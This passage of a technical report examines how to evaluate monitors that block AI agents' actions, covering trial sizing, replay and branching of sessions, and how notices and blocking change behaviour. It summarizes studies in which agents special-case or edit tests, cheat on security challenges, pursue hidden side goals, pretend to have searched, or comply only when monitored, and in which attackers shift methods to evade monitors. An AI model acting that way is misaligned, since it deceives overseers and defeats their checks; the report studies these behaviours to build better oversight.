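**sessions per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

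Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of sessions with harm in the two groups, and 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. If the shares are 2% and 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 flagged sessions per group. If 3% of sessions are flagged, reaching that number requires about 77,000 sessions per group, or 154,000 in total.

The trial would record about 46 flagged sessions with serious harm in log-only mode and about 23 under enforcement. Even with exactly those counts, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. If enforcement lowered the rate only to 1.5%, the trial would need almost five times as many sessions.

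Restricting the analysis to flagged sessions helps less for serious harm than it did for task completion. If serious harm also occurs in unflagged sessions at a rate of 0.04% of all sessions, the overall rates are 0.10% and 0.07%. An analysis of all sessions would then need about 148,000 per group, roughly twice as many as the restricted analysis, compared with almost 19 times as many for completion. The difference is smaller because few unflagged sessions contain serious harm, so they add little noise to its rate, whereas many fail to complete the task and add a lot of noise to the completion rate. The restriction still greatly reduces reviewing, to about 4,600 sessions.

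Assigning flags separately would require many more sessions to estimate the rate under enforcement. With the mix of one, three and six flags in the earlier example, the effective sample size was about 7% of the flagged sessions. Matching the precision of 2,300 directly enforced sessions would therefore take roughly 33,000 flagged sessions, or 1.1 million sessions in all. Teams that assign flags usually need a statistical model to reduce this number.

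### An experiment with review at each tool call

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this design on AI agents. In the main experiment, a customer-support agent handled simulated retail requests from the τ-bench Retail benchmark. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, a coin flip determined whether the call went to a stronger model for review or ran directly. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The researchers recorded whether the agent completed the task.

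Sawarni and colleagues define three effects. For reviewing an order cancellation, they answer these questions:

| Effect | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Blip with randomized continuation | How much does reviewing this cancellation change task success if later calls still get coin flips? |
| Blip with no-treatment continuation | How much does reviewing it change task success if no later call is reviewed? |
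| Policy gain | How much does task success change if every cancellation is reviewed and no other call is, compared with no reviews at all? |

"Blip" is an existing statistical term for the effect of one treatment in a sequence. Policy gain is the most relevant quantity for choosing a rule. It isn't the sum of the blips, because an early review can change which calls the agent proposes later.

They estimated the effect with randomized continuation and the doubly robust estimator described earlier. Because the coin's probability is known, a poor prediction of the outcome doesn't bias the estimate. The weight involves only the current coin flip, so it doesn't compound over long sessions.

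For the other two effects, weighting would have to use the whole sequence. For one of the agents, GPT-5 nano, the prediction models allowed for 28 earlier decisions in a session, and 28 coin flips would give a weight of 2^28, or about 268 million. Sawarni and colleagues instead used structural nested mean models, which predict the effect of a review from features of the situation, such as the proposed tool, earlier errors and how far the task has progressed.

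The retail analysis works backward through four phases of the task. It first estimates the effect of a review in the last phase, then adjusts each session's outcome to approximate what would have happened if the calls in that phase had followed the target rule. It uses the adjusted outcomes to estimate the effect in the phase before, and so on. Every session contributes, including those whose coin flips didn't match the target rule. This avoids the enormous weights, but the result depends on having the right model for the effects.

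For GPT-5 nano, review improved task success on average, both for calls that looked up information and for calls that changed something. Among the changes, the effect was clearly positive for cancelling orders and changing items but uncertain for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect on lookups was close to zero, which hid a positive effect on lookups of account details.

Sawarni and colleagues then checked the policy gains for GPT-5 nano by running nine review rules directly, with 456 episodes each, and comparing the results with estimates from 2,280 randomized sessions. Both methods found a gain for all nine rules, and the direct result fell inside the estimate's 95% interval for eight. This is encouraging, since one set of sessions provided the estimates for every rule. But the nine comparisons aren't independent, because the estimates share those sessions and the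 same no-review baseline. The check also provides little evidence about other agents or about rules that depend on features the statistical model omits.

In a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, agents complete tasks on a simulated phone. Each agent ran 3,096 sessions, and the analysis covered 33 tools in 49 overlapping groups. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls in the time and calculation group raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to a tool that builds timestamps raised the score by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). If review had no effect anywhere, two or three of the 49 intervals would still exclude zero by chance. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat such results as candidates for separate trials.

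The ImpossibleBench experiment randomized an attack instead of a safeguard. A Qwen3.5 Flash agent tried to solve coding problems, some with contradictory tests. After each of its first five failed submissions, it received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to edit the tests, which its instructions prohibited. In 1,218 episodes, the encouraging note raised the chance of a detected violation by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and 9.4 points after the fifth, although the intervals overlap. It raised the chance by 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests passed, but by only 0.3 points when fewer than half did. The effect of an intervention can thus depend on when in a session it occurs, and a trial that randomizes whole sessions wouldn't show this.

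Estimating any of the three effects requires that sessions don't affect each other and that every decision the target rule would make had some chance of occurring. The structural models also need the features to capture how the effect of a review varies. If review helps only when the customer has given a wrong order number, and no feature records this, the estimates can be biased and their intervals too narrow. Randomization doesn't prevent this error. Good agreement on the effect with randomized continuation wouldn't rule it out either, because the model could still be wrong about other rules.

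These results can't be applied to a monitor that blocks, because many reviews ended in approval and changed nothing, and in others a stronger model supplied a better call. A team could adapt the design by flipping a coin only at flagged actions, to decide whether to deny each one rather than whether to review it. Denials might then reduce task success, as bare denials did in *LEANGUARD*, because a denied agent has to find the better call itself.

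## Replaying and simulating what follows a block

A team that isn't ready to block live sessions can try to work out from saved ones what blocking would have done. Engineers use the word "replay" for four different ways of doing this:

| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | What it can estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescoring | Saved actions with their context, and a new monitor | New verdicts on the old actions | Flags and error rates on the logged path |
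| Deletion | Saved sessions and their flags | The old sessions without the flagged actions | Remaining harm and lost tasks, but only if the agent would have carried on unchanged |
| Branching | The saved state just before a flag, the agent and a denial | New continuations that run in a sandbox | Remaining harm, harmless actions blocked and tasks lost |
| Simulation | A saved session, the agent and a model that makes up tool results | New continuations with made-up results | The same quantities as branching, if the made-up results are accurate enough |

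### Rescoring an old log

Rescoring runs a new monitor on the input saved with each logged action. The new verdicts and an audit sample together give the monitor's precision, recall and false positive rate on those actions. The verdicts also show where the monitor would first have intervened in each session. That point would be the same under enforcement, by the first-flag result.

A new monitor run on old logs needs the information that was available when each action occurred. If it checks a live permission table, it will evaluate an action from March against today's permissions. The logs should also come from log-only mode, because once an older monitor blocks an action, the rest of the session follows a denial that the new monitor might not have issued.

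### Deleting the flagged actions

An analyst using deletion goes further, removing the flagged actions and treating the remaining ones as the session that would have happened under enforcement. In the branch-cleanup session from the start of the report, the analyst would remove the command that deleted the remote branches but keep whatever the agent did after receiving the command's success message.

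In the earlier example with 630 harmful actions, deleting the 450 flagged ones would leave 180. That count is correct only if exactly 40 harmful actions follow a first block.

Cutting off the whole session at the first flag is valid if the monitor ends the session there. This leaves the 140 harmful actions that blocking can't prevent, although a user who restarts the task could add more.

Deletion assumes that the recorded data would have been the same under the new rule, which *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls the "exogenous trace" assumption. The paper studies video players, which choose a picture quality for each few seconds of video. Researchers often test a new player by replaying recorded network speeds, but those speeds partly depend on the quality the old player chose. One such replay predicted that a redesigned player would stall 1.34 times as much as a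 rival, but in real use it stalled 0.7 times as much.

Their method uses data from a randomized experiment to infer the hidden network conditions. Its error in predicting stalls was at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay. A similar correction for agents would need sessions with randomized blocks, and would probably be harder because the hidden conditions of a coding session are more complicated than network capacity.

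### How far forked sessions drift from the log

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a logged coding session stops being useful for predicting what would happen after a change. The agents used either a small or a large Qwen3 model to try to fix real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Gonuguntla forked each session at 30% and 70% of its length, rebuilt the environment by rerunning the recorded commands, and let the other model take over. A control fork from the same point continued with the original model.

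The table shows the average share of the logged states after the fork that were still valid, meaning that they came before the first command that differed from the log:

| Original model | Fork point | Same model continues | Other model takes over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 30% | 27% | 3% |
| Small | 70% | 63% | 34% |
| Large | 30% | 74% | 8% |
| Large | 70% | 86% | 39% |

After an early swap, 92% to 97% of the logged states no longer applied. This measure compares the exact text of commands, so it can count two commands with the same effect as different.

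More than 90% of the small model's control forks and about half of the large model's also drifted from the log, even though Gonuguntla set both models to always choose their most likely output. The rebuilt environments are unlikely to be the cause, since 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated commands returned the same success or error code as before. Gonuguntla attributes the small model's drift to how the server ran that model. A team that compared one blocked continuation with the log would therefore mistake some of this drift for an effect of the block.

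Gonuguntla then tested whether logs could predict the outcome of a swap. The prediction was the new model's result when it did the same task alone. It was right in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because the agents failed almost every task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the actual result was a success. It missed three successes and predicted two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases.

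This study swapped models and did not block anything. After a block, the same model continues with one unexpected result in its history, which could cause more or less drift than switching to a new model. The study supports the idea that a change in the middle of a session quickly makes the rest of the log invalid, but it doesn't estimate how large this effect is after a block.

### OpenAI's forecasts from regenerated responses

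OpenAI has tested a form of simulation on a much larger scale to forecast how a new model will behave once it is released. Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. The company takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last response and has the new model write another. The model graders mentioned earlier then count misbehavior in the new responses. After the release, OpenAI uses the same graders to measure the real rates and check its forecasts.

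OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search.

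When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. With smaller changes included, the forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

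Williams and colleagues also separated errors caused by changes in what users asked from errors caused by differences between the simulation and the live product. They regenerated GPT-5.4's responses in GPT-5.4's own conversations, where a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A team that simulates blocking can run the same check by simulating sessions with no block and comparing the results with the log.

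OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The conversations also need to resemble the agent's real work. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with public chats from 2023 and 2024. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six types of misbehavior most connected with agents as for the others.

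A team can regenerate a single response to see how often agents react to a first denial by retrying, asking the user or trying a workaround. The team replaces the flagged action's result with a denial and generates the next action without running it, so this needs no sandbox. A denied action changes nothing in the environment, so the next action depends only on the agent's context and the denial. To learn how the session ends, though, the team needs results for the later actions.

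### Making up tool results for coding agents

For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model make up the tool results. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn, which could include many tool calls. The simulating model had four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
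- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

As a test of realism, another model received a real and a simulated version of the same turn and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, its simulated rates of misbehavior were close to those in its real traffic.

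These results are encouraging, but neither check involved a block. The original session helps the simulator less when the agent takes a very different path, as Williams and colleagues point out, and a denial may cause the agent to do so. A simulated result can also be believable but wrong. If an agent responds to a denial by trying another way to delete the remote branches, the simulator has to predict whether the server would accept the command. "Deleted" and "permission denied" would be equally believable, but only the deletion would count as harm.

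An agent might also behave differently if it notices the simulation. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. It classified at least 98.9% of sessions from ordinary benchmarks as tests.

### Learned models of the environment

A world model is a model trained on logged sessions to predict what the environment returns after each action. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built one called ADWM in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. The agent chooses an action, ADWM generates the next observation, and the two alternate until the task ends. ADWM also predicts the reward, so the average reward over many simulated sessions estimates how well the agent would do. It generates each observation as a whole, in a compressed numerical form, because generating it word by word would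 let an early mistake affect everything after it.

The tests of ADWM covered four benchmarks, including online shopping and simulated household tasks, and used logs from different agents than the ones being evaluated. In each of six comparisons, ADWM ranked versions of an agent by expected performance. Its rank correlation averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, where 1 would mean a perfect order. The best older estimator averaged 0.48.

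The ranking was fairly easy, however. The versions differed in how many of the agent's actions had been replaced with random ones, from none to all. Five of the six comparisons had only five versions each, and the 95% interval for the weakest result ran from −0.91 to 1. Liu, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a correct ranking doesn't mean the predicted success rates are right.

The older estimators did badly in part because they had to weight each session by how likely the new agent was to take every logged action, and these weights spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude. Estimating the effect of a blocking rule avoids that problem because the agent stays the same. But a world model trained on a log-only record would have few examples of what happens when an agent works around a denial, which is what it would need to predict. For now, such models seem more useful for choosing which blocking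 rules to test first than for estimating how much harm would remain.

### A protocol for branching at the first flag

Branching avoids most made-up results by running the agent's actions in a restored copy of its environment. It requires what *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a forkable sandbox. In such a sandbox, a fixed series of actions has the same possible results, with the same probabilities, whether it runs from a restored state or the original one.

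The protocol has nine steps:

1. Fix the agent's model version and sampling settings, the text of the denial, the rule for later flags and the number of denials that ends a session.
2. Have the monitor give its verdict before each action runs. At the first flag in a session, save the files, the running processes and the agent's full context, then let the live session continue.
3. Choose flagged sessions at random, with known probabilities.
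4. Restore each chosen state in a sandbox with no access to live services, and put copies or simulators of those services in their place.
5. For the denial branch, return the denial in place of the flagged action's result. Keep blocking whatever the monitor flags, and continue to the end of the task.
6. For the control branch, start from the same state but let the flagged action run. Log later flags without blocking them.
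7. Run each branch several times.
8. Label harm and task completion by the same standard in both branches.
9. Subtract the control average from the denial average for each session, then average these differences over the sessions, using inverse-probability weights if the chances of selection differed.

The first step matters because an agent's reaction depends on the text of the denial, as in *LEANGUARD*, and on the model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested how models react when a search tool refuses to answer a question that its documents can't answer. With the refusal, three models declined to answer 83.7% of such questions, up from 24.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2%, up from 1.4%. A team therefore can't save money by running the branches with a cheaper model.

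The sampling settings should also match those in live use. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a way to produce training data by branching, where only the decision at the fork is random and the model then always continues with its most likely output. This reduces noise, but using it to simulate a block would measure the effect on an agent that behaves more predictably than the deployed one.

In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 sessions had a flag. Suppose the team branches 100 of the 300 and runs each branch four times. Agents complete the task in 58% of control runs and 47% of denial runs, so blocking lowers completion by 11 percentage points in flagged sessions. Over all sessions, completion drops by about 0.3 points, from 83.8% to 83.5%.

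The precision depends on the number of sessions, n, and the number of runs per branch, m:

**variance = [variance of the true effect between sessions + (control run variance + denial run variance) / m] / n**

Run variance is how much the outcome varies when the same branch is run again. If the variance between sessions is 0.04 and the run variance of each branch is 0.15, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the 95% interval for the drop is about 4 to 18 points. A randomized trial would need about 430 flagged sessions in each group for the same precision, because each session gets only one of the two treatments. If enough flagged sessions are available, branching more of them is better than repeating each one. The same 800 runs spread over 400 sessions would give a standard error of 2.9 points.

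The control branch is also a check on the sandbox. If agents completed 60% of the same 100 sessions in the original log, chance could easily explain the drop to 58% in the control runs. A large gap would mean that the sandbox was changing the outcome.

Branching can also test actions that are too dangerous for a live trial. For example, the control branch can delete a copy of the production database, so the team can estimate what blocking such actions prevents.

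### What a branch cannot restore

A snapshot covers only the machine the team controls. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that payments and sent messages often can't be undone, because the agent doesn't own the systems that received them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that none of the recovery tools built for agents removes the need to reconcile effects on outside services.

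Connecting a branch to live services can do real damage. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before a payment to a simulated bank. The agent paid again in all ten trials. Banks can detect repeated requests by their reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number each time.

The team therefore has to simulate outside services even in a branch, and the results can be no more accurate than those simulations. Branching is most reliable for work that stays inside a repository or a test database, and least reliable for work that involves email, payments or shared servers. For that work, the team can run a small trial with randomized enforcement to check whether the branches predict what happens in live sessions.

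The user's replies are also hard to reproduce. After a denial, an agent may ask the user for permission, and in a branch a model usually has to answer in the user's place. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which made the agents more successful than they were with people.

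Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. In a denial branch, a simulated user who readily clarifies the request would make blocking seem less disruptive than it is. Comparing with the control branch doesn't cancel this error if agents ask for help more often after a denial. The team could measure the difference by having people replace the simulated user in a sample of the branches.

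Saving the state is fairly quick. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured two existing sandboxes that took 0.8 and 1.1 seconds to save their full state and 0.6 and 0.4 seconds to restore it. Copying the files and repeating the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per restore. *Planarian* (2026) can avoid some of the delay by saving the state while the model works out its next action. The saved state needs to include memory as well as files. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that restarting a container from its files alone loses whatever was in memory. A test server that the agent had started, for example, would no longer be running.

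The continuations require more resources. Li and colleagues used branches to train a coding agent, with up to four forks in each session, which raised computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. Branching all 300 flagged sessions in the example, with four runs of each branch, would produce 2,400 continuations, and someone would have to label the harm in each. Even that may be too few to measure rare harm. If serious harm occurred in 1% of the 1,200 control runs, there would be only about 12 cases, and several could come from the same session.

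## How agents and people change when blocking is live

A randomized trial compares agents that have the same instructions and work in the same month, so it measures how denials affect behavior within a session. When blocking is switched on for everyone, the operator may also tell the agent that a monitor checks its actions, or the agent may infer this, and it may then behave differently from its first action. Over the following weeks, users and attackers may adapt to the monitor, and prompts and training may change in response to it.

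A trial that randomizes blocking misses both of these changes. If every agent in the trial reads the same notice, it affects the blocking and log-only groups alike, so comparing them doesn't show its effect. The same is true of slow adjustments that reach both groups. For example, an attacker who drops a method because half the attempts fail also stops using it in the log-only group.

### How a monitor changes its own test data

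Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence the outcome they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write θ for a rule's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises while the rule is in use. The rule's performative risk is its average loss on the cases it produces:

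**performative risk of θ = average of loss(case, θ) over cases drawn from D(θ)**

A log-only record gives the average loss over cases that arose without blocking. The average over cases that arise with blocking live can differ if blocking changes what agents, users or attackers do.

Take the monitor from the start of the report, which flagged 500 of 100,000 actions. Suppose that after deployment agents propose only a quarter as many harmful actions, and the monitor's error rates stay the same:

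| | Log-only mode | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful actions proposed | 120 | 30 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 100 | 25 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Base rate | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Recall | 83% | 83% |
| Precision | 20% | 6% |

Precision falls because there is less harm to find while the number of false alarms hasn't changed. A team that tracked only precision would wrongly conclude that the monitor had got worse. An estimate based on the log would have been 20 missed harmful actions, but only 5 get through.

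The chance of misbehavior at a given score can also change. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of borrowers who looked risky but can repay once a new model offers them cheaper loans, so the same recorded details go with a different outcome. Likewise, if agents respond to denials by rewording their commands, a low score may no longer correspond to the same chance of misbehavior as in the audit sample.

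Retraining on recent data doesn't always help. Suppose that a team can choose between two monitors. The strict one catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, while the lenient one catches 60% and flags 0.1%. A missed harmful action costs as much as 20 wrong blocks. Agents and attackers respond to the monitor in use, so there are 300 harmful actions in 100,000 under the lenient monitor and 50 under the strict one. The costs, counted in wrong blocks, are:

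| Monitor in use | Harmful actions proposed | Cost of the strict monitor on these data | Cost of the lenient monitor on these data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 300 | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| Strict | 50 | 1,100 | 500 |

While the lenient monitor is in use, the strict one looks better in the data, so the team switches. A month later, little harm has occurred, the lenient monitor looks better in the new data, and the team switches back. The strict monitor is the better choice because it costs 1,100 when in use, compared with 2,500 for the lenient one. But the team learns this only by comparing what each monitor cost while it was running.

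Perdomo and colleagues call a rule stable if it is the best choice for the data it produces. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable rule if the loss has a suitable shape and small changes to the rule cause only small changes in the data. Neither monitor here is stable. Their framework also assumes that a rule always produces the same distribution of data, which is too simple when attackers remember what worked last time.

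### What one added sentence did

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) measured how notices affect a coding agent when nothing blocks it. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark that alters the tests of programming problems so that no correct solution can pass. Every pass is therefore a cheat, and no reviewer has to judge it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated by special-casing, that is, writing code that recognizes the altered test and returns the answer needed to pass.

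Ghosh ran the same 60 impossible tasks with and without one extra sentence in the agent's instructions, along with 30 of the original, solvable tasks:

| Added sentence | Cheats on 60 impossible tasks | Passes on 30 original tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22 | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to check for cheating | 8 | 29 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 | 28 |
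| "This session is recorded." | 6 | 29 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 | 28 |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of the four reductions. With the AI-reviewer notice, for example, the agent stopped cheating on 15 tasks and started cheating on one. The number of honest passes barely changed, although a test of 30 tasks could detect only a large drop. When Ghosh later reran two of the conditions side by side, the agent cheated on 24 tasks without a notice and 6 with the recording notice.

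The cheating didn't appear to move elsewhere. In another condition, the agent had a second shell that its instructions falsely described as unrecorded. It cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, never through the second shell. The study could have missed a modest shift but would probably have detected a return to the original rate.

### Deterrence or a clearer rule

The sentence that worked best does not mention an observer, so a notice may work partly by clarifying the rule. When an agent's tests contradict its task, it has to decide which to follow, and without guidance it may treat passing the tests as the goal. The AI-reviewer notice also mentions cheating, so it hints at a rule as well as announcing a check.

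Instructions alone had large effects in other experiments too. In *ImpossibleBench*, two loosely worded prompts led GPT-5 and o3 to cheat more than 85% of the time, while a stricter one lowered the rates to 1% and 33%, respectively. The sentence that Yang and colleagues added about what an agent could change, described earlier, eliminated unauthorized proposals on their tasks. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and tested 23 models. Explicit instructions to avoid actions that people would disapprove of were among the features with the largest effects, but a hint that people would review the agent's actions was not.

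Clarification doesn't fully explain the drop in cheating, though. The message "This session is recorded" states no rule, but it still reduced cheating from 22 tasks to 6. It may lead the agent to expect a check, or it may suggest that ordinary professional standards apply. Ghosh concludes that the data can't separate the effect of reminding the agent of the rule from the effect of making it expect detection.

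Why a notice reduces harm matters to a team deciding whether to block. If the reduction comes mostly from the clearer rule, the team can get the same benefit by editing the prompt while the monitor stays in log-only mode. If it comes from the agent expecting to be detected, the effect depends on the agent continuing to believe the notice. A team that adds a notice, clarifies its rules and starts blocking on the same day won't know which change reduced the harm.

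### Other models and other notices

The size of the effect varies between models, but Ghosh provides little evidence of this because he tested notices almost entirely on Sonnet. Haiku 5.5 went from 2 cheats to 1 with the AI-reviewer notice. Opus 5.5 cheated on 5 of 90 comparable tasks without a notice and wasn't tested with one.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compared 22 models on 23 security challenges, in which the agent has to find a hidden string by exploiting a flaw. Here, cheating means looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test machine. The researchers counted attempts even if they failed. One prompt had no rule against cheating, one had a plain rule, and one listed forbidden actions, said that the test was monitored and threatened automatic failure. The table gives the share of tasks with an attempt to cheat:

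| Model | No rule | Plain rule | Detailed rule, monitoring notice and threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2% | No valid run | 43.5% |

Each model attempted each task once per prompt, so some of these differences are chance. Still, Gemini 3 Flash's rise from 7 tasks to 16 is a good reason not to assume that a notice tested on one model will work on another. The strictest prompt combined three changes, so its extra effect can't be attributed to the monitoring notice.

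The cheating that remained under that prompt shifted from web searches toward probing the test machine. A monitor designed around web searches would therefore have caught a smaller share of the cheating, even though the total amount fell.

These tasks are artificial. Ghosh's agents could only cheat or fail, which is unusual in ordinary coding, so the rate of 22 in 60 can't be used to estimate the base rate in real sessions. The percentage reductions may not carry over either. A reminder may work on an agent that special-cases a test to finish a task, but an agent that misunderstands which branches the user wants to delete has no reason to think the reminder applies.

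Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tested observation more directly but didn't measure misbehavior. In 100 sessions, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI has consciousness. There were 20 sessions for each of five descriptions of who was watching. The main measure was how much the variety of words increased between the first round and the last:

| What the instructions said | Increase in word variety |
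| --- | --- |
| University researchers observe and evaluate the debate | 24.9% |
| Unnamed observers evaluate the debate | 24.2% |
| An AI auditor evaluates the debate | 22.2% |
| Nobody observes the debate | 20.6% |
| Researchers are the audience but don't evaluate it | 17.7% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the highest and lowest figures for word variety differed significantly. The study therefore didn't establish a difference between observed and unobserved agents, or between agents observed by humans and those observed by AIs. Messages for the non-evaluating audience were clearly longer, but only by about 3%. The results show that a description of the audience can affect style, but they come from one model and one topic. Word variety is also weak evidence of whether an agent would delete the wrong files.

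A notice may also do little if the agent's instructions encourage the misbehavior. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town of ten Grok agents that could steal from or intimidate one another. Recording every action and telling the agents so made no clear difference. Runs averaged 8.7 crimes with recording and 12.3 without, but individual runs ranged from 0 to 33. One agent, instructed to create conflict, committed most of the crimes. In a later study, it received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

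The other agents committed 11 crimes when a recording proved every accurate report, compared with 28 when proof was uncertain. But their instructions also said that proof was certain. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who designed the recording system, point out that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it.

### Attackers, users and training over time

In log-only mode, attackers have no reason to avoid methods the monitor recognizes, because every method still works. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of attacks of one kind and 40% of another. If 80% of attacks are of the first kind, recall is 80%. Once blocking starts, attackers may switch methods until only 20% of attacks are of the first kind, which would lower recall to 50% without any change to the monitor.

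Fraud and credit teams expect this sort of response. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes credit customers who change their financial details to game a model until it stops working, but it offers this as an illustration and does not measure the effect. A model can also perform poorly after deployment because blocking hides outcomes, as in Manapat's account of Stripe.

A detector doesn't necessarily reduce the behavior it targets, either. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) analyzes people who may disguise their use of a language model to avoid a penalty. It proves that a detector can't increase their use if disguise is effectively impossible, or if the net gain from disguise doesn't grow with the amount of use being hidden. If neither condition holds, someone who plans to disguise the work anyway may have a reason to use the model more. This result is theoretical, but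 it explains why a team shouldn't assume that fewer flags mean less of the targeted behavior.

Users may check an agent's work less carefully if they believe that a monitor will stop anything dangerous. If users and the monitor catch harm independently, the share that gets through is (1 − monitor's recall) × (1 − share that users catch). Suppose that users catch 30% without a blocking monitor and 10% with one:

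| Monitor's recall | Harm that gets through if users stay careful | Harm that gets through if they check less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 14% | 18% |
| 20% | 56% | 72% |

Without a monitor, 70% would get through, so the weaker monitor would make matters worse, though a good one would still help. The size of this effect for coding agents is still unknown. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but that study didn't compare people with and without a blocking monitor. A team can measure the effect by comparing how often users open the agent's changes, interrupt it or undo its work before and after blocking starts.

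Training can cause a different kind of change. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) built a model that valued helping users and knew how oversight worked. They then trained it to follow business rules that made it less helpful, such as to recommend a more expensive plan than the customer needed. They scored only monitored sessions, so the model earned the same reward whether it always followed the rules or did so only when monitored.

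Before this training, the model followed the rules more often when monitored, by 1 to 18 percentage points across three settings. Afterwards, the average gap was 43 to 95 points. A comparison model without the added values showed no such gap in two of the settings after the same training and only some in the third, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces this behavior. But it gives developers who train on enforced sessions a reason not to assume that an agent will behave the same way where the monitor has no coverage.

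### Separating notices from denials

Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a partial model for a trial in *Interactive Monitoring*. They gave agents an ordinary task and a hidden side goal, and told them that a live monitor might ask questions. Agents completed the side goal in 46.0% of runs when the monitor asked no questions and 20.7% when it questioned them intensively about their actions. Both groups had the same instructions, including the notice about the monitor, so the difference measures the effect of the questions and not of expecting oversight.

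A two-by-two trial measures both. The team randomly assigns sessions to one of four groups, with or without a notice and with or without blocking. Suppose that each group has 10,000 sessions, and that harmful actions run in this many of them:

| | Monitor only logs | Monitor blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | 200 | 90 |
| Notice | 120 | 60 |

The notice alone reduces the number of harmful sessions from 200 to 120. Adding blocking reduces it to 60, for a total reduction of 140. A trial that randomized blocking only among agents with the notice would measure the reduction of 60 from blocking, but not the reduction of 80 from the notice. Without the notice, blocking prevents 110 harmful sessions, because it also stops some of the harm that the notice would have prevented.

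If the labels are correct and sessions are independent, the 95% interval is about 45 to 115 sessions for the notice's effect and about 34 to 86 for the effect of blocking among agents with the notice. Blocking prevents 50 more harmful sessions without a notice than with one, but the interval for that difference is 8 to 92. A trial large enough to measure each effect may still be too small to show how they interact.

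All four groups should have the same written rules, so that the notice adds only the information that a monitor is present. The notice should be true for both groups that receive it. "A monitor may block some actions" is true of a session before random assignment, but "every dangerous action will be blocked" would be false in the log-only group.

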